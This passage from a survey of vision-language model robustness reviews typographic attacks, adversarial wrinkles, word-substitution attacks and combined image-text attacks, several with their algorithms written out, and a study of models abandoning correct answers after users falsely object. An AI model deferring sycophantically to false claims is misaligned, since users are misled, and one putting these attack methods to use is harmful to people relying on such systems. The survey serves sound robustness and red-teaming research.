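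A word whose embedding is already close to the image's should need a smaller perturbation. Wang and colleagues tested this on 30,940 ImageNet photographs that an open version of CLIP had classified correctly, using 579 one-word class names as the misleading words. The attack success rate rose with the cosine similarity between the word and the clean image. For a dragonfly, the method picked "lycaenid", a kind of butterfly, and for a baseball it picked "ballplayer". But for a pizza it picked "sidewinder", a snake, so a word close to an image in the encoder's space is not always close in meaning.

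They also put a different word on each image, because an attacker who submitted many images with the same word would look suspicious. They asked InstructBLIP, a generative model, to choose between the correct class and the written word. Random words lowered its accuracy from 62% to 49%, and words chosen for their similarity to the image lowered it from 63% to 39%. Guessing would give 50%, so the second result is clear evidence that the writing steered the model. The paper also reports that result as an attack success rate of 61%, but the model already got 37% of the clean images wrong, so the writing accounts for only 24 percentage points.

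CLIP learned to read as a by-product of its training, which rewards any feature that helps match an image to its caption. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that half the images in LAION-2B, a widely used training set, contain text. If a caption repeats the name on a shop sign, an encoder that can read the sign will find the right caption more easily than one that only recognises a shop. This training does little to make the encoder separate the word "taxi" from a picture of a taxi.

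### Sticky notes in 1,162 photographs

For the SCAM dataset, nine people photographed objects next to a sticky note with an unrelated word on it. The 1,162 photographs cover 660 object labels and 206 words. Westerhoff and colleagues made two more versions of each photograph, one with the writing covered in the note's colour and one with the word added back in a digital font. Every model chose between the object label and the word.

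| Model | Writing covered | Handwritten | Digital font |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | 99.2% | 33.9% | 26.4% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 99.2% | 81.4% | 75.5% |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% | 61.5% |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% | 85.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.1% | 52.0% | 64.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% | 83.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% | 90.3% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% | 94.6% |

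Across 99 paired encoders, the handwritten notes lowered accuracy by 26 points on average and the digital ones by 36. Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that digital writing is a reliable substitute for real notes. It does produce the same kind of failure, but for these encoders it overstates the drop in accuracy by about ten points.

Training data makes a large difference. Ten encoders with the same ViT-B/16 architecture but different training datasets scored between 68% and 92% on the handwritten notes. The amount of training also varied. The seven best had each processed about a billion training examples, while two of the three worst had processed 13 and 34 billion. More training may make encoders better at reading, and so more easily misled by the writing. The weakest encoders in the study, trained on about 13 million examples, scored roughly 75% with or without the writing, presumably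 because they can hardly read. But the amount of training doesn't explain all of the variation, since the seven encoders with equal training ranged from 71% to 92%. The one at 71% was trained on image-caption pairs that OpenAI's CLIP had rated as good matches, which may have passed on CLIP's tendency to favor written words.

In generative models, the language model can make up for a weak encoder. Both LLaVA-1.6 models in the table use the same CLIP encoder, but the larger one is far more accurate. Westerhoff and colleagues also trained a version of LLaVA-1.5 with an encoder whose accuracy drops 25 points when the notes are added, instead of 65. This version scored 45.5% on the handwritten notes, below the original's 54.7%, and was also less accurate without the writing. Adding "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks" to the prompt made no clear difference.

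For the generative models, choosing the word "taxi" is an error, because they are asked which entity the image depicts and a person would say "clock". It is less clearly an error for the paired encoders, because they rank texts by how well they match the whole picture, which includes the word "taxi".

### The parts of CLIP that carry the word

The encoder can give the wrong answer even when it still represents the object. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) printed wrong class names on ImageNet photographs and trained simple classifiers on CLIP's summary vector after each layer, one to identify the object and another to identify the word. Accuracy for the object rose gradually across the layers, while accuracy for the word stayed low through the first half of the network, then rose steeply and passed 99% at the last layer.

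The word enters the summary vector through attention heads, which each determine how much information the vector takes from each patch. To find the heads responsible, Hufe and colleagues printed words at the bottom of 10,000 photographs and ranked the heads by the share of their attention to the image that fell on the writing. Starting at the top of the ranking, they set each head's contribution to the summary vector to zero and kept the change if it improved accuracy on images with misleading words. They stopped before accuracy on ordinary images had fallen by a full percentage point.

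In the smallest model, ViT-B, this procedure switched off 8 of 144 heads. Accuracy on images with wrong words rose from 46.9% to 66.8%, and accuracy on clean images barely changed (74.4% before, 75.0% after). A few heads in the later layers therefore cause nearly three quarters of the drop in accuracy. Hufe and colleagues could also weaken the attack gradually by shifting these heads' attention away from the patches.

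Switching off these heads also makes the model worse at reading. Its accuracy at recognising a word from a short list of candidates fell from 55.5% to 25.0%. The method changes only the summary vector, so it may not protect generative models such as LLaVA, which takes its visual information from the patch vectors. Even for CLIP, finding the text with separate software and blurring it was a cruder defence but worked better. It raised accuracy to 68.5% for ViT-B and to 79.6% for a larger model, which reached only 68.8% when heads were switched off instead.

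Hufe and colleagues also tested a CLIP model adapted to diagnose skin lesions. On one set of images, misleading labels lowered its accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and switching off the heads raised it to 81.4%. Medical images often carry real annotations, such as the "R" that marks the right side of an X-ray. Relying on a label is therefore more understandable here than with the clock, though an error could do much more harm.

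### Writing that answers the question

When an image contains misleading writing, the meaning of the words affects accuracy much more than their appearance. Lu, Yin and Huang (2026), in *QuISE*, edited the misleading writing in 600 images and put the same questions to Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-8B. The models averaged 88.9% accuracy before the writing was added and 57.1% with it. Blurring, fading, tilting or shrinking the words, or changing their font, raised accuracy only to 64.6%. Deleting the words or changing their meaning raised it to 86.6%.

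Lu and colleagues then tested words with different meanings on 1,810 image-question pairs. Words unrelated to the question did little harm, whether or not they described something in the picture. Wrong answers of the kind the question asks for, such as the wrong colour name when the question is about a colour, did considerably more harm.

This helps explain why good results on SCAM do not carry over to other typographic tests. SceneTAP plans its writing to fit the scene, and in the self-generated attacks a vision-language model composes the misleading text for each image. These are the accuracies with the writing present:

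| Model | SCAM | SceneTAP | Self-generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.7% | 71.9% | 17.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-8B | 92.9% | 72.3% | 11.3% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 78.7% | 59.3% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.1% | 86.8% | 54.8% |

The paper does not give clean accuracy for each set, so ordinary mistakes may explain part of the low scores. But when Lu and colleagues replaced the suspicious words with irrelevant ones, accuracy on the self-generated attacks rose to 76.7% for GPT-4.1-mini and 63.7% for Qwen, so the writing had caused a large part of the failures. The replacement had a drawback similar to that of switching off attention heads, since Qwen lost about a fifth of its performance on questions that require reading.

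Tests on Gemini show the same contrast in newer models. Chen and Ghadiyaram (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*, added on-screen text to videos and counted how often the model gave a wrong answer chosen in advance. On questions about a visible object, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave that answer in 1.5% of cases and Gemini 3.7 Flash in 2.6%. On WorldSense, a harder multiple-choice set, the rates were 41.0% and 56.7%. Without the added text, the models gave those answers in about 10% of cases.

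The two sets of questions differ in difficulty and in the attack's message. Both models answer about 97% of the object questions correctly on clean videos, but only 67% to 69% of the WorldSense questions. The spoken attack named an object for the object questions, but for WorldSense it said "The answer is:" followed by one of the options. A model might reasonably give such a statement some weight when its own answer is uncertain, but uncertainty can't explain all of the effect. Gemini 3.7 Flash got 31% of the clean WorldSense questions wrong, so even if all of these switched to the planted answer, the attack must have changed its answers from right to wrong on at least another 26% of the questions. The same message typed into the prompt worked about as well, which suggests that the model processed the video well enough but relied on the wrong source.

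### Two texts in the same place

*Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, September 2026) found a clearly perceptual failure. Each of its 300 images contains two texts in the same space, one drawn in thin, sharp outlines and the other in soft shading. In one example, the outlines read "SORRY ROBOT" and the shading reads "HAPPY HUMAN". Ten people, with no limit on time or viewing distance, read both texts correctly in 96% of the images.

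When asked to transcribe everything, six models from the GPT-5.6, Gemini and Claude families read the outlined text in 80% to 99% of the images, but none ever read the shaded text. When a more detailed prompt explained that there were two texts and told the models to ignore the outlines and attend to the shading, no model got the shaded text right in more than 1% of the images. A model might defensibly have read the simple prompt as letting it stop after the first text, but the detailed prompt ruled out that reading.

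When İncidelen and colleagues shrank the images from 512 to 64 pixels a side, the sharp outlines disappeared and every model read the shaded text in at least 93% of cases. The large images contain all the information in the small ones, so the outlines must prevent the models from using it.

The models also failed in different ways. With the detailed prompt, Gemini 3.6 Flash returned an average of 1.87 texts per image, so it usually made up a second one. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 1.02, so it nearly always left out the second text, as it was instructed to do if it could read only one.

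### Searching for the worst wrinkle

Folds and shadows also change how a picture looks without changing what it shows. To find the most harmful version, a tester can describe the change with a few numbers and use a search program to adjust them. In *When Surfaces Lie* (March 2026), Hu, Sun and colleagues did this for wrinkles like those in cloth or paper.

Their method treats the photograph as if someone had printed it on a flexible sheet. The height of the sheet at a point (u, v) is the sum of large, medium and small wrinkles. At each scale s, the height is

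z_s(u, v) = Σₖ a_s · φ_s(dₖ) · exp(−λ_s · dₖ)

Here dₖ is the distance from the point to the k-th wrinkle centre, φ_s is a wave, a_s sets the wave's height, and λ_s sets how quickly it fades. The result looks like ripples from several stones dropped in a pond. The large wrinkles have two to four centres, and the small ones have up to eight. The program then moves each point sideways in proportion to the slope of the sheet, which stretches the picture in some places and squeezes it in others. Finally, it multiplies the brightness by b + β · ẑ, where ẑ is the height rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Because b is between 0.4 and 0.8, the lowest parts of the sheet lose 20% to 60% of their brightness.

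A genetic algorithm searches over the wave heights, fading rates, frequencies, sideways shifts and brightness settings, but the program draws the wrinkle centres at random. Each round, the algorithm renders the photograph with eight candidate settings and scores the results. It carries the best over to the next round and fills the other places by combining or altering settings or drawing new ones at random. Until the classifier makes a mistake, 70% of the score depends on how low its confidence in the correct class is and 30% on how similar the image is to the original. After that, the score depends only on similarity. The search needs the model's output probabilities but no gradients, and it may try 350 versions of each photograph.

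Hu and colleagues ran it on 300 photographs from COCO and compared the results with three earlier methods, which manipulate natural light, shadows and general illumination. The table shows accuracy for four CLIP models:

| Model | Clean | Natural light | Shadow | Illumination | Wrinkles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97% | 94% | 84% | 46% | 43% |
| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98% | 97% | 82% | 64% | 58% |
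| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 98% | 97% | 95% | 84% | 66% |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93% | 93% | 79% | 51% | 42% |

On OpenCLIP, the illumination method, ITA, does nearly as much damage as the wrinkles, and the three-point difference on 300 photographs could easily be chance. On EVA-CLIP, the wrinkles are clearly more harmful. A second version of the wrinkle method, labelled "random", left accuracies of 52%, 68%, 75% and 53%. The paper does not define "random", but if it means wrinkles with random settings, most of the damage requires no search.

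The wrinkled images also misled generative models that were not used in the search. Accuracy on visual questions fell from 68% to 45% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 63% to 32% for a version of BLIP-2. Under ITA, it fell to 48% and 38%, respectively. LLaVA-1.5's encoder is closely related to the CLIP model used in the search, so the attack transfers to it more easily than to a closed model. Some captions described things that were not in the image, such as a guitar in a street scene with buses.

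We can be less sure that a person would still give the correct answer for every wrinkled image. Hu and colleagues call the changes visually subtle, but when they had GPT-4o rate how natural the images looked, it gave the clean photographs 3.65 and the wrinkled ones between 2.29 and 2.72. No people took part in the evaluation. A search through 350 versions could find one in which the wrinkles break up a small object, and the classifier's mistake would then be understandable. The measure of similarity in the score should discourage this, but when the researchers gave it more weight, the attack generally became stronger and the images looked less natural.

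All the wrinkles are also digital, and they deform the whole scene, including the sky and the road. The experiment is therefore closest to photographing a creased print. It provides little evidence about how well a model recognises a creased shirt in an otherwise normal photograph.

### The April 2026 audit of natural variation

Some unedited pictures mislead models. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 models on such pictures and on typographic attacks. The models were four ordinary CLIP encoders, six CLIP encoders hardened against optimised noise, four SigLIP2 encoders, four PaLiGemma2 models (which join a SigLIP encoder to a language model) and four BLIP-2 models.

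They used three types of test image:

- **Typographic attacks.** These included RTA-100, a set of 1,000 photographs of objects with misleading physical labels, and existing test images with a wrong word printed on them.
- **ImageNet-A.** This is a collection of 7,500 unedited photographs to which the classifier ResNet-50 gave less than 15% confidence in the correct class. People identify about 90% of them.
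- **Generated animals.** A genetic algorithm searched for prompts such as "two green dogs wearing clothes stretching on a foggy day" that made an image generator produce pictures a classifier would get wrong. After eight rounds, the prompts misled the classifier more than 84% of the time. The test used 100 pictures of each of ten animals.

In classification, ordinary CLIP scored 38.3% on the generated animals, where guessing would give 10%. The hardened versions scored 34.2% on ImageNet-A and 31.6% on RTA-100, both below ordinary CLIP's scores. SigLIP2 did best in nearly every condition.

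The second task was segmentation, in which the model marks the pixels that belong to a described object. The main score was the area shared by the model's region and the correct one, divided by the total area the two cover. All the models did reasonably well on clean images and much worse on the generated animals and on images with printed words. SigLIP2 again kept the most accuracy. The printed words hardly affected BLIP-2, but its segmentations were poor in general. In question answering, PaLiGemma2 was the most stable, and BLIP-2 models with the language model FLAN-T5 withstood printed words and generated animals better than those with OPT. The paper presents the scores for these two tasks only as charts. The encoders also had to be paired with different decoders and language models, so a difference between two systems may not come from the encoder.

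The ImageNet-A results are good evidence of real perceptual errors, because people do so much better on the same photographs. The results on generated animals are more doubtful, because a search for pictures that a classifier gets wrong will also favour pictures in which the generator drew the animal badly. A green, clothed dog in fog may not look much like a dog. Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues used CLIP's own similarity score, rather than human judges, to check that the pictures still showed the right animal. They also don't say which classifier guided the search. If it was a CLIP model, CLIP's low score on the test partly reflects how they chose the pictures.

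Software also produced the answer keys for the other two tasks on ImageNet-A and the generated animals. GPT-4o wrote the questions and answers, and a segmentation program drew the outlines. Both kinds of image are hard for automatic systems by design, so some answers marked wrong may be correct.

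## How sensitive are the models to changes in the text alone?

Rewording a question without changing its meaning usually moves a model's accuracy by only a few percentage points, but it can change a much larger share of the individual answers, up to 38% in one medical test. Garbled letters and deliberately chosen word substitutions can do more damage, though the substitutions often change what the text means.

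### One question in many forms

Text has no equivalent of the pixel budget ε, because swapping a single word can preserve a question's meaning or reverse it. Testers therefore sort changes by level (characters, words, sentences, answer format) and have to check separately whether the meaning has changed. *Enhancing Vision Language Corruption Robustness using Cross-Distribution & Prompted Denoisers* (Latif et al., 2026) shows one question in 18 altered forms. The first five changes in this table come from that paper, and the last three are invented examples of other common changes.

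| Change | Example | Does the correct answer survive? |
|---|---|---|
| None | where are the two blue lego figures in the picture? | |
| Keyboard typos | whwre ate the ywo blie legi fihures in the oicture? | Yes, with some effort |
| Look-alike digits | where are the two b1ue lego fi9ures in the picture? | Yes |
| Abbreviations | where r the 2 blue lego figures in the pic? | Yes |
| Synonyms | where are the two azure lego statues in the photo? | Probably, but "statues" could suggest other objects |
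| Paraphrase | Can you tell me the location of the two blue lego figures? | Yes, unless the model just replies "yes" |
| Irrelevant addition | I took this on Sunday. Where are the two blue lego figures? | Yes |
| Answer format | Choose one: A) on the shelf, B) on the floor | Yes, but the options give the model a hint |
| Option order | Choose one: A) on the floor, B) on the shelf | Yes, but the correct letter changes |

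Latif and colleagues tested five models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash and LLaVA-1.6, on multiple-choice questions, and Gemini was the most robust. Look-alike characters, keyboard typos and synonyms caused some of the largest drops in accuracy. Answers to counting questions varied most with the type of change, while answers to commonsense questions stayed mostly stable.

The clearest failures come from homoglyphs, characters from other alphabets that look almost the same as the original letters. A person reads the same question, but the model receives different character codes and splits them into different tokens. The synonym results are weaker evidence, since "azure lego statues" doesn't describe quite the same thing as "blue lego figures".

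This experiment also corrupted the images in its main condition, so the results show which text changes are worse than others but not how much changing the text alone lowers accuracy. The human baseline of roughly 80% has the same limitation. Latif and colleagues treat it as a 20-point drop, which assumes that people would have answered every clean question correctly.

They also had a language model repair each question before passing it to the vision-language model. All five models did best with repaired questions, though two of them also needed cleaned images to reach their best results. Repair can't always recover the original wording. In the published example, it turned "azure" back into "blue" but left "statues" unchanged.

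An older comparison found that text changes did more harm than image changes. *Benchmarking Robustness of Adaptation Methods on Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* applied 35 kinds of text corruption to CLIP-BART, which combines a CLIP encoder with a small language model. At the highest severity, the fully fine-tuned model kept 74% of its VQAv2 accuracy under text corruption and 85% under image corruption. On GQA, the figures were 67% and 89%. Character-level changes were especially harmful.

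These averages combine text changes that differ widely in severity. On VQAv2, the standard deviation across text corruptions was 22 percentage points, compared with 5 for image corruptions. Some text methods delete all the nouns or verbs, which could turn "What color is the dog?" into "What is the?" The benchmark checks whether the meaning survives, but few questions seem likely to pass without their nouns.

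### BERT-Attack: searching for the most damaging word

A tester can also search for the words that harm a particular model most. The standard method is BERT-Attack, which Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) designed for text classifiers. It uses BERT, a language model that predicts words from the context on both sides, and needs the target model's output scores but not its gradients.

It begins by ranking the words in a text S by importance. For each word i, it puts a blank in the word's place and measures how far the score o for the correct label y falls:

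Iᵢ = o_y(S) − o_y(S with word i blanked out)

BERT then reads the original sentence and proposes the K most likely words for each position. Li and colleagues leave the original word visible because replacing it with a blank would remove information about its meaning. In "I like the ___", "dog" fits as well as "cat". The method discards function words such as "the". For tasks about positive and negative opinions, it also discards antonyms, because BERT does not reliably distinguish them from synonyms.

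The method starts with the most important word and tries each candidate on the target model. If one produces a wrong label, the search ends. Otherwise, the method keeps the candidate that lowers the correct label's score the most and moves on to the next word.

Testers attack the embeddings of an image-text matching model because it has no fixed label to target. *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (2022) describes two targets, the vector from a single encoder and the combined vector from a fusion encoder. Testers then measure a word's importance by how far the embedding moves when they remove it. In *MAA* (2025), the search chooses the substitute word that moves the text's features furthest from those of the original image-text pair.

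Suppose the caption "A man rides a horse on the beach" has a matching score of 0.31 with its photograph. Blanking out "horse" lowers the score to 0.20, a larger drop than for any other word. BERT's candidate replacements are "pony", "donkey" and "bike", which give scores of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.18. The search selects "bike" because it gives the lowest score, and the caption is now false. These numbers are invented, but the procedure allows this outcome.

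The risk of changing a text's meaning is greater when the text is short. On restaurant and business reviews averaging 157 words, BERT-Attack lowered a classifier's accuracy from 95.6% to 5.1% by changing 4.1% of the words, or about six per review. The altered reviews had an average similarity of 0.77 to the originals, as measured by a separate language model. In another task, the classifier judged whether a statement follows from a given text. The statements averaged eight words, and changing about one word in each lowered accuracy from 89.4% to 7.4%, but the similarity was only 0.40. Captions and visual questions are closer in length to these statements than to the reviews.

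Results on retrieval also suggest that word substitutions change the meaning of the text. *Boosting Transferability in Vision-Language Attacks via Diversification along the Intersection Region* (2024) computed substitutions on four models and tested each set on all four. The attack success rate was between 9% and 12% on ALBEF and between 27% and 30% on a CLIP transformer, depending on the model used for the search. The choice of search model therefore hardly mattered, whereas image noise usually loses much of its effect on models other than the one it was computed on. One plausible explanation is that the new words describe the photograph less well, which should affect every model. If so, some of the attacks counted as successes are cases where the model behaved correctly.

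### A changed response may not be a wrong one

Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models*, looked for the smallest change that affects a model's response. For text, they took 1,000 questions of more than 20 words each from MMMU, a set of university-level problems in 30 subjects, and altered them in three ways:

- **Characters.** They added, deleted, repeated or reordered letters.
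- **Words.** A GPT model replaced words with synonyms or words that fit the context.
- **"Sentences".** They inserted strings of random characters at the start, middle or end. The original sentences were not reworded.

The researchers varied the amount of each of three kinds of text change. All three altered more than 30% of GPT-4o's responses, the highest rate among the models tested, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's responses changed least. Over some ranges, adding more errors made little further difference.

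These figures don't directly measure accuracy. If a model changes 30 of 100 answers, nine from right to wrong, eight from wrong to right and 13 from one wrong answer to another, its response change rate is 30%, but its accuracy falls by one point. Chen and colleagues also don't report how often GPT-4o's response changes when it receives the same question twice, so some of the changes measured for it may be ordinary variation.

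They suggest that larger models that follow instructions better are more vulnerable because they notice errors in the prompt. This doesn't explain why synonyms, which contain no errors, also changed more than 30% of responses. Gemini's stability doesn't fit this explanation well either.

In another part of the study, JPEG compression at a quality of about 60 changed none of GPT-4o's responses. This is weak evidence that text matters far more than the image, because the compression test used MME, a set of mostly simple perception tasks. A model is more likely to assign similar probabilities to several answers on a university-level problem.

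Two medical studies from late 2026 report both how often answers changed and how much accuracy changed. One of them, *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026), asked models to rate the density of breast tissue and assign BI-RADS categories, the scale that radiologists use to grade suspicious findings. Rewording changed 3% to 38% of the density answers and 5% to 22% of the BI-RADS answers. The change in accuracy ranged from −5.4 to +1.8 points. InternVL changed 37.6% of its density answers, but its accuracy rose by 1.3 points.

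Most of these changes were from one wrong answer to another. The paper attributes the fragility to the surface form of the task, since a model that had read the image would give the same answer each time. The pattern also fits a simpler explanation, that the models can't read many of the mammograms and the wording changes their guesses.

*What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) found that paraphrasing changed 8% to 23% of the answers from four systems that answer questions about microscope slides, but had no detectable effect on accuracy. SlideChat, the most stable system, changed a quarter of its answers when only the sentence introducing the task varied. Adding one line that gave Qwen3-VL a persona, however, significantly changed its accuracy.

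### The order of the options

Changing the answer options can harm performance more than rewording the question. Shuffling the options changed far more answers than rewording did in the mammography study, and shifting the options lowered accuracy in the pathology study.

The pathology test also shows why models are sensitive to changes in the text. A model could do fairly well by preferring certain letters, since always choosing the one that was most often correct would have scored 40.7%. Removing the slide had no detectable effect on SlideChat's accuracy and only a small effect on that of another system, WSI-LLaVA. A model that answers without using the image must rely mostly on the wording and position of the options.

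When the same study replaced the correct option with "none of the above", accuracy fell sharply. This test is harder than shuffling because it changes the correct answer, and the model must reject every specific option instead of choosing the most plausible one. A tester should therefore report it separately from changes that only reorder the options.

### Which rewordings change the answer?

Models' answers to simple questions about clear images are fairly stable when the wording changes. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) asked for the colour of an object in eight ways, from "What color is the {object}?" to "Identify the color of the {object}." For LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL2, a rephrased question gave the same result as the original in 93.9% of cases on average, and all eight versions agreed in 81.7%. For a larger InternVL model with 26 billion parameters, agreement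 was only 80%. It did worst on the versions beginning "Can you tell me" and "Describe".

The study also reversed a question about size by asking which object was smaller. Agreement was between 48% and 54%, close to chance, which the paper attributes to models matching keywords without really comparing the objects. The result looks more like guessing, because a model that ignored the word "smaller" would keep naming the larger object, and agreement should then be near 0% or 100%, depending on the scoring.

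Models answer harder questions less consistently. Rosenfeld and colleagues had a language model write ten rephrasings of each question in NaturalBench, a set of difficult questions about ordinary photographs. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the same answer to every version for 67% of the questions. Its accuracy was 85% on those and 78.7% overall, which implies about 66% on the rest. When the questions were translated into 11 languages, with a request to answer in English, its answers stayed the same for 61% of them. No one checked the rephrasings or translations, so some may have changed the meaning, but inconsistency is still a useful sign that an answer may be wrong.

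The largest study of rewording covers chest X-rays. *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) pairs 26,850 questions with 92,856 paraphrases written by GPT-4. GPT-5-mini kept a paraphrase only if it would have the same yes-or-no answer as the original question for every possible X-ray. On a sample of 500 pairs, Claude Haiku 4.5's decisions matched GPT-5-mini's 91.6% of the time.

The share of answers that flipped ranged from 3% to 37% across models. The type of paraphrase made a large difference:

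| Type of paraphrase | Example | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | "pneumothorax" becomes "collapsed lung" | 6–8% |
| Sentence structure | active becomes passive | 10–15% |
| Framing of presence | "Is there X?" becomes "Is there any sign of X?" | 25–35% |

The last type is the most doubtful. A radiologist might see a possible sign of pneumonia without being willing to say that the patient has it, so the two questions can have different correct answers. GPT-5-mini judged them equivalent, but no radiologist appears to have reviewed the paraphrases. GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku also had high flip rates of 19.3% and 22.8% on X-rays from one hospital, but these rates come from the 500 questions whose answers flipped most often across models, so they are weak evidence of how often answers flip in typical use.

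Sadanandan and Behzadan warn that a model with a low flip rate may be ignoring the image. When they replaced the X-ray with a grey rectangle, MedGemma-27B gave the same answer 85% of the time and MedGemma-4B 66.4%. The larger model also changed its answer less often under paraphrase (9.4% against 18.2%). The warning is sound, but their evidence for a general trade-off between stability and use of the image is weak. In their main results on X-rays from the same hospital, the larger model had the higher flip rate (10.6% against 6.7%).

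Training can reduce the problem without such a trade-off. Fine-tuning a few middle layers of MedGemma-4B lowered its flip rate from 6.7% to 4.2% and raised its accuracy from 88.3% to 89.9%. Fine-tuning all the layers lowered the flip rate further, to 3.3%, but accuracy on X-rays from a Spanish hospital fell to 40%, compared with 82.1% when only the middle layers were fine-tuned.

*Evaluating Small Vision-Language Models on Distance-Dependent Traffic Perception* (2025) found that rephrasing questions changed accuracy by 1.9 to 5.0 points on average, depending on the model. The paper suggests that adding the single word "currently" may push models towards answering "No" whatever the picture shows, but the same rewording often had different effects on different models.

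### False statements about the image

A user might write "There is no dog in this picture" about a photograph of a dog. The sentence doesn't change the correct answer to a question about the dog, but unlike a typo, it gives the model a reason to answer differently. Some deference is reasonable, because users sometimes know more about a picture than a model can see in it. A wrong answer can therefore come from poor perception, too much deference to the user, or both.

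Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1–V3*, tested 12 open models with 256 million to 10 billion parameters for sycophancy, which they define as abandoning a correct answer for an incorrect one after the user disagrees. Each model received 6,400 two-turn prompts, covering five categories of manipulation and ten levels of difficulty. Because a sycophantic model answered correctly before the user disagreed, perception alone can't explain its failure.

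To look for a link between sycophancy and vision, Shah and colleagues used the features from each model's vision encoder to predict brain scans of eight people looking at photographs. Models whose features better predicted activity in the early visual cortex, which processes edges and other simple patterns, tended to be less sycophantic (r = −0.44). The link was strongest when the user denied that an object existed (r = −0.60, p = 0.04). They suggest that accurate low-level vision helps a model resist false claims.

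This result is tentative because it is based on only 12 models. The 95% confidence interval for the first correlation runs from −0.74 to −0.03, but an ordinary significance test gives p ≈ 0.15. The second correlation is the only significant result among 30 combinations of brain region and type of manipulation, and chance alone would produce one or two. Overall similarity to brain activity had no significant relationship with sycophancy.

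A model that never changed its answer would also get a perfect score on a test made up only of false objections. Adding cases in which the model is wrong and the user correctly objects would show whether it can use the picture to tell true objections from false ones.

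## What does changing the image and the text together add?

Image noise is much more likely to fool an unfamiliar image-text matching model if the tester also changes a word of the caption. Most of this gain comes from the word change alone, and the two changes reinforce each other only slightly. The altered caption may also no longer describe the picture, in which case the model is right to reject it.

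### How two changes can cancel out

An attack that works with image noise alone can fail once the tester changes the text too. *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models* gives an example in which ALBEF compares a photograph with a sentence that correctly describes it. Noise on the photograph made ALBEF label the two as contradictory. When the researchers also replaced a word in the sentence without taking the noise into account, ALBEF's output was correct again.

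Changing the image and the text together can reduce their similarity more than changing the image alone, but the two changes can also cancel out. Suppose a model like CLIP embeds a photograph and its caption 70 degrees apart, a cosine similarity of 0.34. Noise turns the image embedding 30 degrees further away, and the similarity falls to −0.17. If a new word in the caption turns its embedding 30 degrees in the opposite direction, the similarity falls to −0.64. But if the caption's embedding turns 30 degrees in the same direction as the image's, the two are 70 degrees apart again and the similarity returns to 0.34.

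In ALBEF, changing the image and changing the text both shift the single joint embedding from the fusion encoder, so their effects add up only if the shifts point in similar directions. Two shifts of length 1 give a total shift of 1.73 if they are 60 degrees apart, but only 0.52 if they are 150 degrees apart. The paper found that when the two changes were chosen separately, the angle between their shifts ranged from 0 to 180 degrees.

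Its remedy, Co-Attack, replaces a word first and then optimises the noise for the altered text. The order makes sense because a tester can adjust pixels in small steps but has to swap words whole. For a model with separate encoders, Co-Attack looks for the noisy image x′ that maximises

D(f(x′), f(x)) + α · D(f(x′), g(t′))

Here f is the image encoder, g is the text encoder, t′ is the altered caption, and D measures the difference between two embeddings. The first term pushes the image's embedding away from its original position, and the second pushes it away from the embedding of the altered caption. The paper sets α to 3, but any value from 1 to 5 worked about equally well.

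When the task was to find the right caption for a Flickr30K photograph, Co-Attack succeeded more often than separately chosen image and text changes. The success rate rose from 65.7% to 70.6% on ALBEF and from 64.0% to 73.8% on CLIP, with each attack tested on the same model used to optimise it. Even when chosen separately, the two changes together worked better on average than one alone. On ALBEF, changing a word succeeded in 7.7% of cases, adding noise to the image in 60.0%, and doing both in 65.7%, so the two changes probably don't often cancel each other out completely.

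### From Sep-Attack to three stages

Later papers use the name Sep-Attack for an attack that computes PGD noise and a BERT-Attack word swap separately and then combines them. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Set-level Guidance Attack*, tested whether Sep-Attack and Co-Attack transfer to other models. They computed the changes on ALBEF and tried them on TCL, which has the same architecture but different training objectives. Co-Attack's joint objective gave it an advantage over Sep-Attack only on ALBEF. Its success rate fell from 77.2% on ALBEF to 15.2% on TCL, slightly below Sep-Attack's 17.6%.

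One cause is that each Flickr30K photograph has about five correct captions. Co-Attack pushes the photograph away from one of them, but on another model the photograph may end up close to a different correct caption. This happened on TCL for 50.5% of the Co-Attack examples that had succeeded on ALBEF.

The Set-Level Guidance Attack (SGA) therefore uses all the captions of a photograph, in three stages:

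1. **Text.** It replaces one word in each caption to make the caption as dissimilar as possible to the clean photograph.
2. **Image.** It optimises noise that lowers the similarity between the photograph, at five different sizes, and all the altered captions.
3. **Text again.** It returns to the original captions and chooses new replacement words, this time using the noisy photograph.

With a noise budget of 2 and a ten-step search, SGA succeeded on TCL in 45.4% of cases, three times as often as Co-Attack. On CLIP with a vision transformer (CLIP-ViT), it succeeded in only 33.4% of cases, four points more than swapping a word and leaving the image unchanged.

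### SimVLA drops a stage

Several later methods kept these three stages and added more complicated objectives. *On Success and Simplicity* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, July 2026) criticised each stage and proposed a simpler method, SimVLA.

One objection to the opening text stage is that BERT-Attack looks for the most important word without using the image. SimVLA also blanks out each word in turn, but it compares each resulting caption with the average embedding of four copies of the image with random noise added. It replaces the word whose absence makes the caption differ most from this average. BERT proposes the substitutes, and SimVLA keeps the one that gives the caption the lowest similarity to the image.

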